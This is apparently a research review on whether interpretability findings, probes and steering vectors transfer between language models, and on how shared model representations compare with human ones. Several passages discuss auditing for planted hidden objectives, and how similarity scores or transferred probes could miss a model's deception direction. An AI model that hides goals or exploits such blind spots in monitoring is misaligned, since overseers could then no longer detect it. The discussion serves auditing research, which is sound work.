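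## Do interpretability findings made on one model hold for another?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activation space that tracks whether the model is about to refuse a request, and the developer then releases a larger model. The finding could "transfer" to the larger model in several senses, each of which requires a different kind of similarity between the two models.

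| What carries over | What the models must share |
|---|---|
| The method: repeating the procedure on the new model also finds a useful direction | Nothing beyond representing the property in a form that the method can detect |
| The kind of feature: the new model also has a refusal direction | The feature, wherever it lies |
| The probe or steering vector, after a learned map | A map, usually linear, that carries this direction to the right place |
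| The probe or steering vector, with no map | The same coordinates |
| The mechanism: both models compute the answer in the same way | The same features and the same computations that connect them |

The rows run only roughly from weak to strong. For example, if two models used the same mechanism in rotated coordinates, the mechanism would carry over, but a probe trained on one model would fail on the other unless it was mapped to the new coordinates.

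The main evidence for convergence is that models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours. This doesn't guarantee that a linear map connects their representations, so a probe trained on one model may not work on another. Findings transfer without a map mostly between models with a common ancestor, such as the embedding models built on BERT. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. For separately trained models, researchers have to learn a map from one model's representations to the other's.

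### Moving features between sizes of one model

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of language models, with both models in each pair from the same family. For each pair, they ran the same text through both models and fitted one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's, and another in the opposite direction. They trained the maps to minimise the squared error of the mapped activations and to undo each other.

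They then started each calculation in one model, mapped the activations to the other, and finished the calculation there. The table gives the average error in predicting the next token.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
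| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues say the joined networks perform nearly as well as the originals. That seems fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma, where going from the small model to the large one raised the error by 39%. No joined network predicted text better than the small model alone.

The same maps can move an SAE. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the large model's activations down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up. Both maps can be folded into the SAE's weights:

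new encoder = P↓ × old encoder, new decoder = old decoder × P↑

Here P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, and the biases change in a similar way. This gives the large model an SAE that was not trained on it. The SAE works, but not well. In Gemma, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

Part of the loss is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, and the 9B model uses 3,584. The transferred SAE can detect and write directions in at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger space, so it misses at least 1,280.

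The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps. The saving depends on already having an SAE trained on the small model. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

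Probes transferred better than whole SAEs. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70M Pythia model and applied to mapped activations from the 160M model was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model.

Steering vectors don't always transfer between models. Chen and colleagues moved vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular European language from one model to another, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. For some languages the transferred vector worked as well as one found in the target model, but for others it hardly worked. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

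### Which features get lost

To see what kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues had another language model change the content of sentences while keeping their structure. They called features structural if they were active in every version (for example, a feature for the last comma in a list) and semantic if they were active in only some (for example, a feature for food).

Chen and colleagues then compared each feature's contribution to next-token prediction in the small GPT-2 with that of its transferred copy in the medium one. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a map from a smaller model will miss many of the concepts that only the larger model has learned.

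A transferred feature can also have an additional effect in the new model. One feature in GPT-2 Small switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After being transferred to GPT-2 Medium, it still switched off a head but also helped activate attention, for reasons that remain unclear.

### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such results in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They propose that if two models share a tokeniser and training data, an affine map can approximately convert the activations at some layer of one into the activations at some layer of the other. They suppose that there is a universal set of features, which each model projects into fewer dimensions. To go from a small model to a large one, the map would take the small model's activations back to the universal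 space, then project them into the large model's space.

But projecting into fewer dimensions discards information that no linear map can restore, so this account predicts only approximate transfer even if the universal features exist.

As evidence for the shared features, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the SAE directions of Gemma 2 9B and those of the 2B model, with 16,384 directions for each. They report an error of about 114, much smaller than for random matrices. The size of this error depends on the length of the directions, however. SAE directions usually have length 1, which would make the total to be explained √16,384, or 128. Fitting entirely unrelated directions would then leave an error of

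128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The random matrices may have given larger errors only because their entries were larger. The comparison also pairs features by their position in each dictionary, and the order of features in a dictionary is normally arbitrary. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a universal set of features.

The steering experiments are more convincing. A map fitted on ten million tokens converted steering vectors from the 2B model into vectors that made the 9B model write in capital letters, mention dogs or answer in French. A transferred vector for refusal changed the larger model's behaviour about as much as a vector found directly in that model, though each data point in this test is based on only 15 responses. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the two kinds of vector changed the model's preferences in similar ways.

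Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, extended this kind of test to directions associated with unsafe use of software tools. They transferred the directions to larger models in three families, using linear maps fitted only on harmless inputs. The transferred directions affected behaviour by very different amounts and were not consistently more effective than directions found in the larger model. In one large model, a control direction computed from shuffled labels had a greater effect than the transferred one, so some of the effect in that model may have little to do with safety.

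In all three studies, the paired models come from the same family. Bello and colleagues list transfer between families as an open problem, mainly because the models split text into different tokens.

### Borrowing labels from another family

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids the token problem by comparing whole passages. For each passage, it records the highest value that each neuron or feature reaches on any token. Its "concept atlas" is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, each already described by an automated method.

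The method has four steps:

1. Run 500,000 passages through Gemma and the new model.
2. Fit the map between the two sets of activations, allowing only a rotation or reflection.
3. Choose atlas features that match a concept, such as chess, and combine them into one vector.
4. Map this vector into the new model, and use it to find neurons related to the concept or to steer the output.

Puri and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, they mapped 100 randomly chosen atlas features into each model and ranked new passages by how well they matched each mapped feature. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the passages that activate the atlas feature come first. The scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for random rankings. The labels carry over much better than chance, but many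 passages are ranked incorrectly.

Larger models had only a slight advantage. Across the Qwen models, average precision rose from 0.39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.42 at 3 billion, while a second measure of the rankings stayed flat. These results only weakly support the idea that transfer gets easier as models grow.

In another test, Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons in a Llama model that had reliable descriptions, generated passages based on each description, and averaged the atlas activations over those passages. The mapped average usually ranked the correct neuron first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.015 by chance.

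The two tests use the map differently. An average over many passages draws on many atlas features at once, so errors in individual features can cancel out, but an auditor who relies on a single label is exposed to any error in it. The 454 neurons were also unusually easy to describe, because the researchers had removed the unreliable ones.

Puri and colleagues tested steering on ten concepts. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the unsteered model, and 100 meant that every output expressed the concept. GPT-2 and the largest Qwen model scored about 24 and 25. Llama scored between 27 and 55 when they steered one layer, and 85 when they steered several together. Steering along random directions scored at most about 7.

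Puri and colleagues say that the method reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100, since nobody has to train and label another SAE. But if the Gemma SAE has no feature for a concept, the atlas can't reveal that concept in Llama, and an SAE trained from another random seed would have given a partly different atlas.

A dictionary trained on several families at once, like that of Ognev and colleagues, would depend less on a single model.

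### Looking at what the atlas leaves out

Labels borrowed from another model are likely to miss what is unusual in a new one, which may be what an auditor cares about most. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) use a reference feature atlas to remove what is already familiar and then study the rest.

They start with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four of them and treat the fifth as the new model. To attach it, they run the same text through all five models, compute the atlas features z from the original four, and fit one matrix D that predicts the new model's activations h. The remainder is

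r = h − Dz

They then train a small SAE on r alone, so its features describe what the atlas could not rebuild.

The atlas left 59% of the variation unexplained when Mistral was the new model, and 73% when Qwen was. Some of this comes from the limits of the dictionary, since 53% of Qwen's variation stayed unexplained even when Qwen was one of the four original models. Still, a remainder this large probably contains many ordinary features along with any suspicious ones.

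To test the audit, Wu and Che trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They compared the features active when the model pursued the objective with those active in control answers. In all six runs (three random seeds per model), the feature with the largest difference matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best match ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the six most distinctive directions in the remainder reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to zero, but could also make the answers generic.

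This is good evidence that subtracting shared features can help isolate an unusual one. But Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know which prompts to use. The planted objectives were also narrow and tied to obvious words, such as the name of the dessert.

The results also depend on which reference models are used. Wu and Che found a group of features in Qwen's remainder that concerned emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing them changed how Qwen answered political questions. They caution that these features might have seemed ordinary if the reference panel had included models with backgrounds more like Qwen's. Likewise, if every model in the panel had learned to deceive its users in the same way, deception would be part of the atlas and the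 audit would not flag it.

### Stitching between unrelated representations

Much of the case for transfer rests on model stitching. However, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two image classifiers can be stitched together successfully even when they rely on completely different information.

In one experiment, researchers coloured the background of handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own colour. A network could then identify a 7 by its shape or by its background colour. They trained one network to use only shape and others to use only colour. They then connected a colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers. At every layer where they tried this, the joined network was more accurate on the coloured digits than the shape network alone.

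The colour network might also have passed along some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour with no digits and stitched it into one trained on grey digits. They fitted and tested the stitch on the patches. The joined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and fed them through a trained stitch into the digit classifier.

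The stitch succeeds because its training rewards only correct labels. If the red patches form one cluster, the stitch can move that cluster to where the second network represents zeros, and that network will output "zero". The stitch needs only ten separable groups, which don't have to contain any information about digits. The control that Bansal and colleagues ran with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network may not separate the classes well enough.

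*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism but argues that a better stitch can address it. According to the paper, this failure occurs because ordinary stitching does not account for which input changes each model ignores. For example, changing an object's colour should change the answer of a network trained to recognise colour, but not the answer of one trained to recognise shape.

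The paper also describes weaknesses in two ways of training a stitch. Training on outputs can be too forgiving, because the stitch may get the right answer by exploiting irregularities in the second network. Training the stitch to reproduce the second network's activations can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that would not affect the later layers. The paper instead proposes training the joined network to imitate the second network's activations from the stitch up to the next-to-last layer.

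The criticism applies less directly to the language-model studies, because Chen et al. and Bello et al. fitted their maps to activations on ordinary text, not to task labels. Random clusters would not let a map predict another model's activations on new passages. But a probe can fail in a similar way. If every false statement in the test data is short, a transferred probe for truth could score well by measuring length.

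### Agreement about the question, disagreement about the answer

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families at different stages of their computation, using 800 problems in math, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

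This suggests that findings about how models process a question are more likely to transfer than findings about how they produce an answer. But the scores are raw CKA, which can be high even for unrelated networks. Usama and Chang found an average score of 0.864 between networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The high early score may therefore come more from the networks' design than from what they learned. The drop in later layers is harder to explain this way.

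They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether another model would. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The probe could have gained those roughly three percentage points just by detecting the kind of problem, since some kinds are harder for most models.

When Usama and Chang removed the directions that predicted correctness, the models changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it, and that convergence reflects shared processing of inputs rather than shared reasoning.

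The experiment supports the first part better than the second. A model may contain signs that a problem is hard without needing them to solve it, so we learn little about how it reasons by removing them. Neither CKA nor the probe compares the steps two models take to reach an answer. But the result does show that a probe can predict something in two models from information that neither model relies on.

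### How a high score can hide a missing feature

A similarity score doesn't establish that two models share a particular feature, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose an old model represents its inputs along 50 uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1. A new model has the same 50 directions and a 51st, uncorrelated with the others, with a variance of 0.5. This extra direction might be active when the model intends to deceive the user.

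In the formula for linear CKA, the numerator adds up the squares of the 50 shared variances, which gives 50. The norm for the old model is √50. The norm for the new model is √(50 + 0.5²), or √50.25. Therefore

CKA = 50 / (√50 × √50.25) = √(50/50.25) ≈ 0.9975

The CKA score is almost perfect, even though nothing in the old model corresponds to the new model's 51st direction. CKA squares the variances, so a direction with half the variance of another gets only a quarter of its weight. The new model could have 46 such extra directions and CKA would still be above 0.90.

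The best linear map from the old model to the new one looks almost as good, explaining 50/50.5, or 99%, of the new model's variance. The missing 1% is the entire 51st direction. Stitching the old model's early layers to the new model's late layers would also not hurt performance on any task that doesn't use this direction.

Tools developed on the old model would not find the new model's 51st direction, and a labelled atlas of the old model would have no entry for it. Transferring a probe can also fail if the old model has 51 directions and the new one has only 50. If the missing direction is the one that a good deception probe reads, the best linear map would turn the probe's weights into zeros, and the transferred probe would give the same output for every input. An auditor who saw only the CKA score of 0.9975 could mistake that constant output for evidence that the new model is not deceptive.

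This doesn't depend on chance agreement, so null calibration would not help. It is a more extreme version of what Koepke and colleagues found between image and language models, where a few broad directions largely determined CKA while many smaller ones did not match.

### Rare properties and deception

A variance of 0.5 is high for a property such as deception, which may be absent from nearly all ordinary inputs. If deception occurs in one input out of 10,000, a sample of 1,024 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no examples. In such a sample, a direction that responds only to deception has no variance, so no similarity score can detect whether the models share that direction.

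Maps between models have the same weakness, because a least-squares fit minimizes the total error and so gives most weight to directions that vary a lot in the text used for fitting. Keeping only the main directions of variation, the usual remedy for noisy maps, makes this worse. The experiments with refusal and unsafe tool use show that some safety-related directions survive a map fitted on ordinary or harmless text, but the results were uneven, so we can't assume that any particular direction will.

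Some of the studies come close to testing deception. Puri and colleagues combined atlas features about secrets and deception, mapped them into Llama, found related neurons there, and steered the output towards the theme. This identifies text about deception, not whether a model is deceiving someone. A detective novel would activate such features even if the model were being honest.

The multiple-choice tasks that Bello and colleagues used include questions about whether the model would agree that secrecy helps it achieve its goals. Transferred steering vectors changed the answers to most sets of questions much as the model's own vectors did, but a model's answers about secrecy may not predict what it does. Usama and Chang transferred a probe for whether an answer was correct, and a model can give a wrong answer without intending to deceive. None of these three tests shows whether a probe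 for a model's own deception would work in another model family.

To test whether a deception probe transfers to a new model, researchers would need examples of that model deceiving and not deceiving, and would have to compare the transferred probe with one trained on the new model. They can tell a model to lie or train a hidden objective into it, as Wu and Che did, though a model that lies under instruction may not use the same internal direction as one that lies without being told to. Checking a probe takes much less data than searching for one. With 400 verified cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. That many cases are easy to collect for refusals, but for deception someone has to establish independently what the model was trying to do.

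## Do the representations that models share resemble human ones?

Networks can share representations that don't resemble human ones. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) give the example of networks trained only to count the red pixels in an image, which would all share that feature even though it has little in common with human vision. To find out whether the representations that real models share are more human than this, researchers compare them with recordings of brain activity and with people's judgements of which things are alike.

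### Brain recordings and odd-one-out choices

Most of the brain recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers usually compare these recordings with a network by fitting an encoding model, a linear map from the network's activations to each voxel's response. This is the regression test with a brain in place of the second network. The network's brain score is the correlation between the map's predictions and the measured responses to new pictures or sentences. Other researchers use RSA, which needs no fitted map.

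Even a perfect model would not score 1, because brain recordings are noisy. The highest score that the noise allows is called the noise ceiling, which researchers estimate from repeated measurements. Suppose a voxel's responses to two showings of the same pictures correlate at 0.36. A model that perfectly predicted the repeatable part of those responses would correlate with the responses to a single showing at about √0.36, or 0.6. A model that scored 0.45 would reach three quarters of that ceiling.

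In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. To get a network's choice, researchers find the pair it represents as most similar and take the remaining picture. Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. Agreement also has an upper limit below 100%, because people disagree with each other. Given a dog, a wolf and a sled, one person may pick the sled and another the wolf.

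### Dimensions that vision models share

Chen and Bonner measured the universality and brain similarity of more than 200,000 dimensions, each a main direction of variation in one layer of a vision network. A dimension's universality is how well the activations of other networks predict it. Its brain similarity is how well a person's fMRI responses predict it, averaged over eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. The table shows the rank correlation between the two measures, before and after controlling for the share of the layer's variance that each dimension accounts for.

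| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies with different random seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network, and brain responses did not predict them. A few were both widely shared across networks and well predicted by brain responses, and hardly any were well predicted without also being shared. Adjusting for the reliability of the fMRI data did not change this pattern.

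The correlation was highest for the untrained networks, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that networks have learned anything human. The shared dimensions of trained networks were much more brain-like than those of untrained ones, which is better evidence. The control also removes 40% to 50% of each correlation, probably because high-variance directions are easier to predict from any source.

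When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the visual cortex rose slightly. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that image and language models agreed most when each was reduced to three dimensions. In both cases, a few broad dimensions seem to account for most of the measured resemblance, so a good RSA score with the brain is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

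The shared dimensions include the subject of a photograph as well as simple properties such as brightness. Near the output of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. These dimensions had an RSA score of 0.37 with a text model's representations of the captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal.

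In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Hosseini, Casto and colleagues as further evidence that the structure models share matches the human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model does. Their own study covers 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions and recorded how strongly every photograph belongs to each one. They then matched dimensions between models and corrected the match scores for chance agreement.

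The most universal dimension scored 0.54 out of 1. That is well below the ceiling of 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated runs of the method on a single model. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object. When people labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions, they saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones and 4% of the most universal.

Mahner and colleagues next divided each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, a small but reliable improvement on the other half's 37%. Chance would give 33%. Models whose dimensions were more universal on average also predicted people's choices better (a correlation of 0.76). They also better predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (0.74).

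Larger models did not have more universal dimensions. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with parameter count and −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy. This counts against the idea that scale drives vision models towards a shared, human-like representation, but doesn't rule it out, because the universality score compares each model with all the others, including weak ones. If strong models resemble mainly one another, as Huh and colleagues found, they need not score higher on average.

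### Where models and people differ

Vision models also represent properties that are less important in other models. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) found both visual and semantic dimensions in an image network. The 2026 paper summarises that result as showing that visual properties dominated. The two studies are compatible if each network has many visual dimensions of its own and shares mainly the semantic ones. In the 2026 study, the less universal dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones, so the human-like part is far from the whole representation.

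*Human alignment of neural network representations* compares models' odd-one-out choices with people's, concept by concept. Researchers could easily recover food and animal concepts from the networks, but agreement with people was weak for sports and royal objects, especially in models trained on ImageNet. Although a crown and a throne look quite different, people group them because of what they know about kings and queens.

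A linear transformation trained on people's choices substantially improved the networks' agreement with people on new images and on two other sets of human judgements. The networks therefore already contained some of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people. Two networks can differ in a similar way when they have the same features but different nearest neighbours.

Du, Fu and Wen (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from language models and from models that also accept images. They used these judgements, which cover less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triplets, to place every object along 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The resulting representations were not identical to human ones, but they also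 matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

This is evidence that the models make human-like judgements, but it is weaker evidence about their internal representations, because the 66 dimensions summarise the models' answers rather than their activations. Two models could compute the same answers in different ways.

The resemblance also depends on the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on about 4,400 words, partly using ratings from 829 people. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to people in areas such as emotion, but less so in sensory and motor experience. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the gains were associated with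 its additional training on images.

### Do larger language models predict brains better?

If larger models converge on reality and the brain represents the same reality, larger models should also become more like the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) checked this prediction against 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used encoding models.

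Several studies fit the prediction. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raises the score by about the same amount. Two other groups found that larger models matched the brain better. Models trained on several modalities often did better than models trained on one, though in one study the advantage appeared in language and social regions but not in visual areas.

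Lin and colleagues offer the most serious challenge. A larger model usually has more activations per layer, which gives the regression more predictors even if the model has learned nothing useful. So they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and counted only what the trained model could predict beyond the untrained one. The advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. The effect of width here resembles its effect on CKA.

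Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Later improvements in predicting text did not improve the match further. The evidence on training for many tasks is also mixed. In a comparison of 25 models, training to follow instructions raised scores for matching the brain by an average of 6%, but a second research group found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

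López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, though not uniformly. That seems too favourable on the question of size, because they judged each study's support qualitatively instead of pooling the results, and the study with the strictest control for width found the opposite trend. Their test is also indirect, because size could make models more like each other and more like brains for separate reasons. We would still need to know whether what the models share is what predicts brain activity.

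### How much do people share with each other?

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared human brains with one another, which provides a useful standard for these scores. They used fMRI recordings from eight people, who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs up to three times. They trained a separate encoder for each person to give similar embeddings to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for a rotation that maps one person's embeddings onto another's, using the method Dar developed for text embeddings. No two people had any training photographs in common.

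They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. For 78% of them, the nearest embedding in the second person's space came from the same photograph, compared with 0.2% by chance. Combining the rotations into a single common space raised the share to 82%. Fitting the map on matched photographs instead raised it to 88% to 89%, so working without matches reduced accuracy fairly little.

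The same researchers also mapped four artificial networks into each person's space. They fitted these maps on matched pairs of photographs and brain responses, which should have made the task easier.

| From | Kind of map | Correct photograph found |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, common space | Rotation, no matched examples | 82% |
| Best vision model | Rotation-like, matched examples | 29% |
| Best vision model | Flexible linear, matched examples | 51% |
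| MiniLM, a text model | Flexible linear, matched examples | 11% |

People resemble one another more closely than any model resembles them. The flexible map did much better than the rotation-like one, which suggests that the best vision models contain much of the relevant information but arrange it differently from the brain. MiniLM, a text model, rarely identified the right photograph, yet its RSA score with the brain after flexible mapping was 0.45, not far below the 0.57 of the vision model DINOv2. MiniLM seems to capture the broad arrangement of scenes but miss the details of individual photographs, as language models do when researchers compare them with vision models.

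The comparison somewhat favours the brains. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used the same type of encoder for all eight people, so the encoder may have contributed to the common geometry of their representations. They also used only the final layers of the artificial networks, and another layer might have matched better. Agreement between people also doesn't show that the brain has converged on reality, because people share a body plan and an evolutionary history as well as the world they live in.

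The researchers also tested how well the common space predicted the original voxel responses. One person's embeddings predicted another person's voxels with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 when the embeddings came from the same person. The 0.43 is a practical reference point for the 0.35, since even a person's own embeddings only partly predict the noisy measurements.

### When a good fit misleads

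A network that matches brain data well doesn't always work like a brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with the human inferior temporal cortex, using 62 pictures of objects. After training and fitting, all nine predicted it well. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that very different models now match neural data about equally well, especially when the fit is flexible.

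This could mean that the networks have all learned the same brain-like representation, or that the fitting hides their differences, since a regression can use only the features that help predict the brain. Chen and Bonner's results support the first explanation, at least for the shared dimensions. They found the same pattern when they matched each dimension with a single counterpart instead of combining many through regression.

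A one-to-one match can still be a coincidence caused by the choice of pictures. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass. A network that measured only how green a picture is would predict the responses of a brain region that detects animals. RSA would have the same problem, because pictures of animals would be close together in both the network and the brain region. Smith and colleagues produced a similar failure when they stitched together networks trained on coloured digits.

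To rule this out, researchers need pictures that separate the two explanations, such as animals on sand and empty green fields. Hosseini and colleagues measure how much vision models differ in how they represent each picture, and suggest that this measure could help make comparisons with brains more demanding. So far they have tested it only on artificial networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is generally favourable to the idea of universal representations, but describes the extent of the match between brains and networks as controversial.

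### Did the models inherit human categories?

Even a real resemblance might come from people rather than from the world. People write the text that language models are trained on, and they take, select and often label the photographs that vision models are trained on. If a model groups crowns with thrones, that may reflect a fact about kings or people's habit of mentioning the two together.

The objection is strongest for language models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models form concept representations that predict people's judgements and align with brain activity. It concludes that models can learn important parts of human concepts from text alone. We would expect the same result if the models had inherited the concepts from the people who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation,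 since the models they studied were weakest on sensory and motor experience, which text may convey poorly.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* presents evidence that language models' representations of captions align with the brain responses of people looking at the captioned pictures. But people chose what to mention in each caption, so the model's representations could reflect human priorities even if the model had learned nothing about the visual world. The match between colour words and human colour perception has the same weakness.

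Labels can't explain all of the resemblance in vision models. Chen and Bonner's study included models trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect whether a photograph had been rotated, tasks that don't require human labels. Mahner and colleagues compared nine models trained on the same photographs and found no significant difference in universality between those that learned from captions and those that used only the images. The macaque results are also hard to explain by language, because macaques do not name objects.

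However, a network's training task still makes a difference. Mahner and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, but for different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least. People chose the classes, so the classifiers may have inherited human categories. Or recognising objects may require more general knowledge of the world than removing noise does.

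Without labels, the training images would still reflect photographers' choices. Bracci (2023) found that networks learn a human-like association between objects and scenes only to the extent that the two appear together in the training images. Cows do stand in fields, but photographers also decide how often to show a field with a cow in it and how often to show an empty one. The test photographs have a similar bias, since the collection used by Mahner and colleagues contains 12 pictures for each of 1,854 kinds of object that people have names for. A stronger test would use images that no person had selected or framed, both to train the models and to compare them with brains.

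## Could models agree with one another and still be unreadable to people?

A representation can be shared by many models, resemble human concepts, or be readable to people, and none of these properties guarantees the others. A representation is readable if people can describe its parts accurately enough to predict what the model will do.

Models can converge whenever a problem has one best solution, but people can read that solution only if it has a reasonably short description in terms they understand. Suppose tomorrow's rainfall in a town is a weighted sum of today's air pressure at 10,000 weather stations, and the weights follow no pattern. With enough varied data, there is only one best set of weights, so any two linear models trained to predict the rainfall will agree almost exactly. Yet the only full description of what they have learned is a list of 10,000 numbers, which people couldn't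 use to explain a forecast.

A network can resemble human concepts and still be unreadable. Most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and a network that copied the process exactly would be just as hard to explain. A network can also be readable without this resemblance. If several networks count red pixels, their shared feature is easy to describe, even though people don't see by counting pixels. Similarity scores that compare models with brains and human judgements therefore don't measure readability.

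### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect the three properties to occur together. It holds that some summaries of the world are much more useful than others, so a wide range of learners, including people, will arrive at the same ones. For example, to predict how a container of gas will affect things across the room, you need to know almost nothing about its molecules beyond a few overall quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If the hypothesis is right, people will usually already have the concepts that many models share.

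Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

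Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one region gives you almost no more information about those in the other.

The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. This is because a mediating latent accounts for everything the two parts of the world have in common, including any information that both contain. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

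Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially accounts for whatever the two have in common. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice must be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree with each other 90% of the time. Alice treats the first station's report as the real weather, and Bob treats the second's as the real weather. Alice and Bob assign the same probability as each other to any given pair of reports, and each latent fully explains the correlation between the stations. But the two latents differ on one day in ten, so neither determines the other. Alice and Bob therefore make the same predictions about the reports using concepts that can't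 be translated exactly into each other.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that side to within twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. For the two weather stations, the same formula allows an uncertainty of 0.94 bits, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

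### From many learners to people

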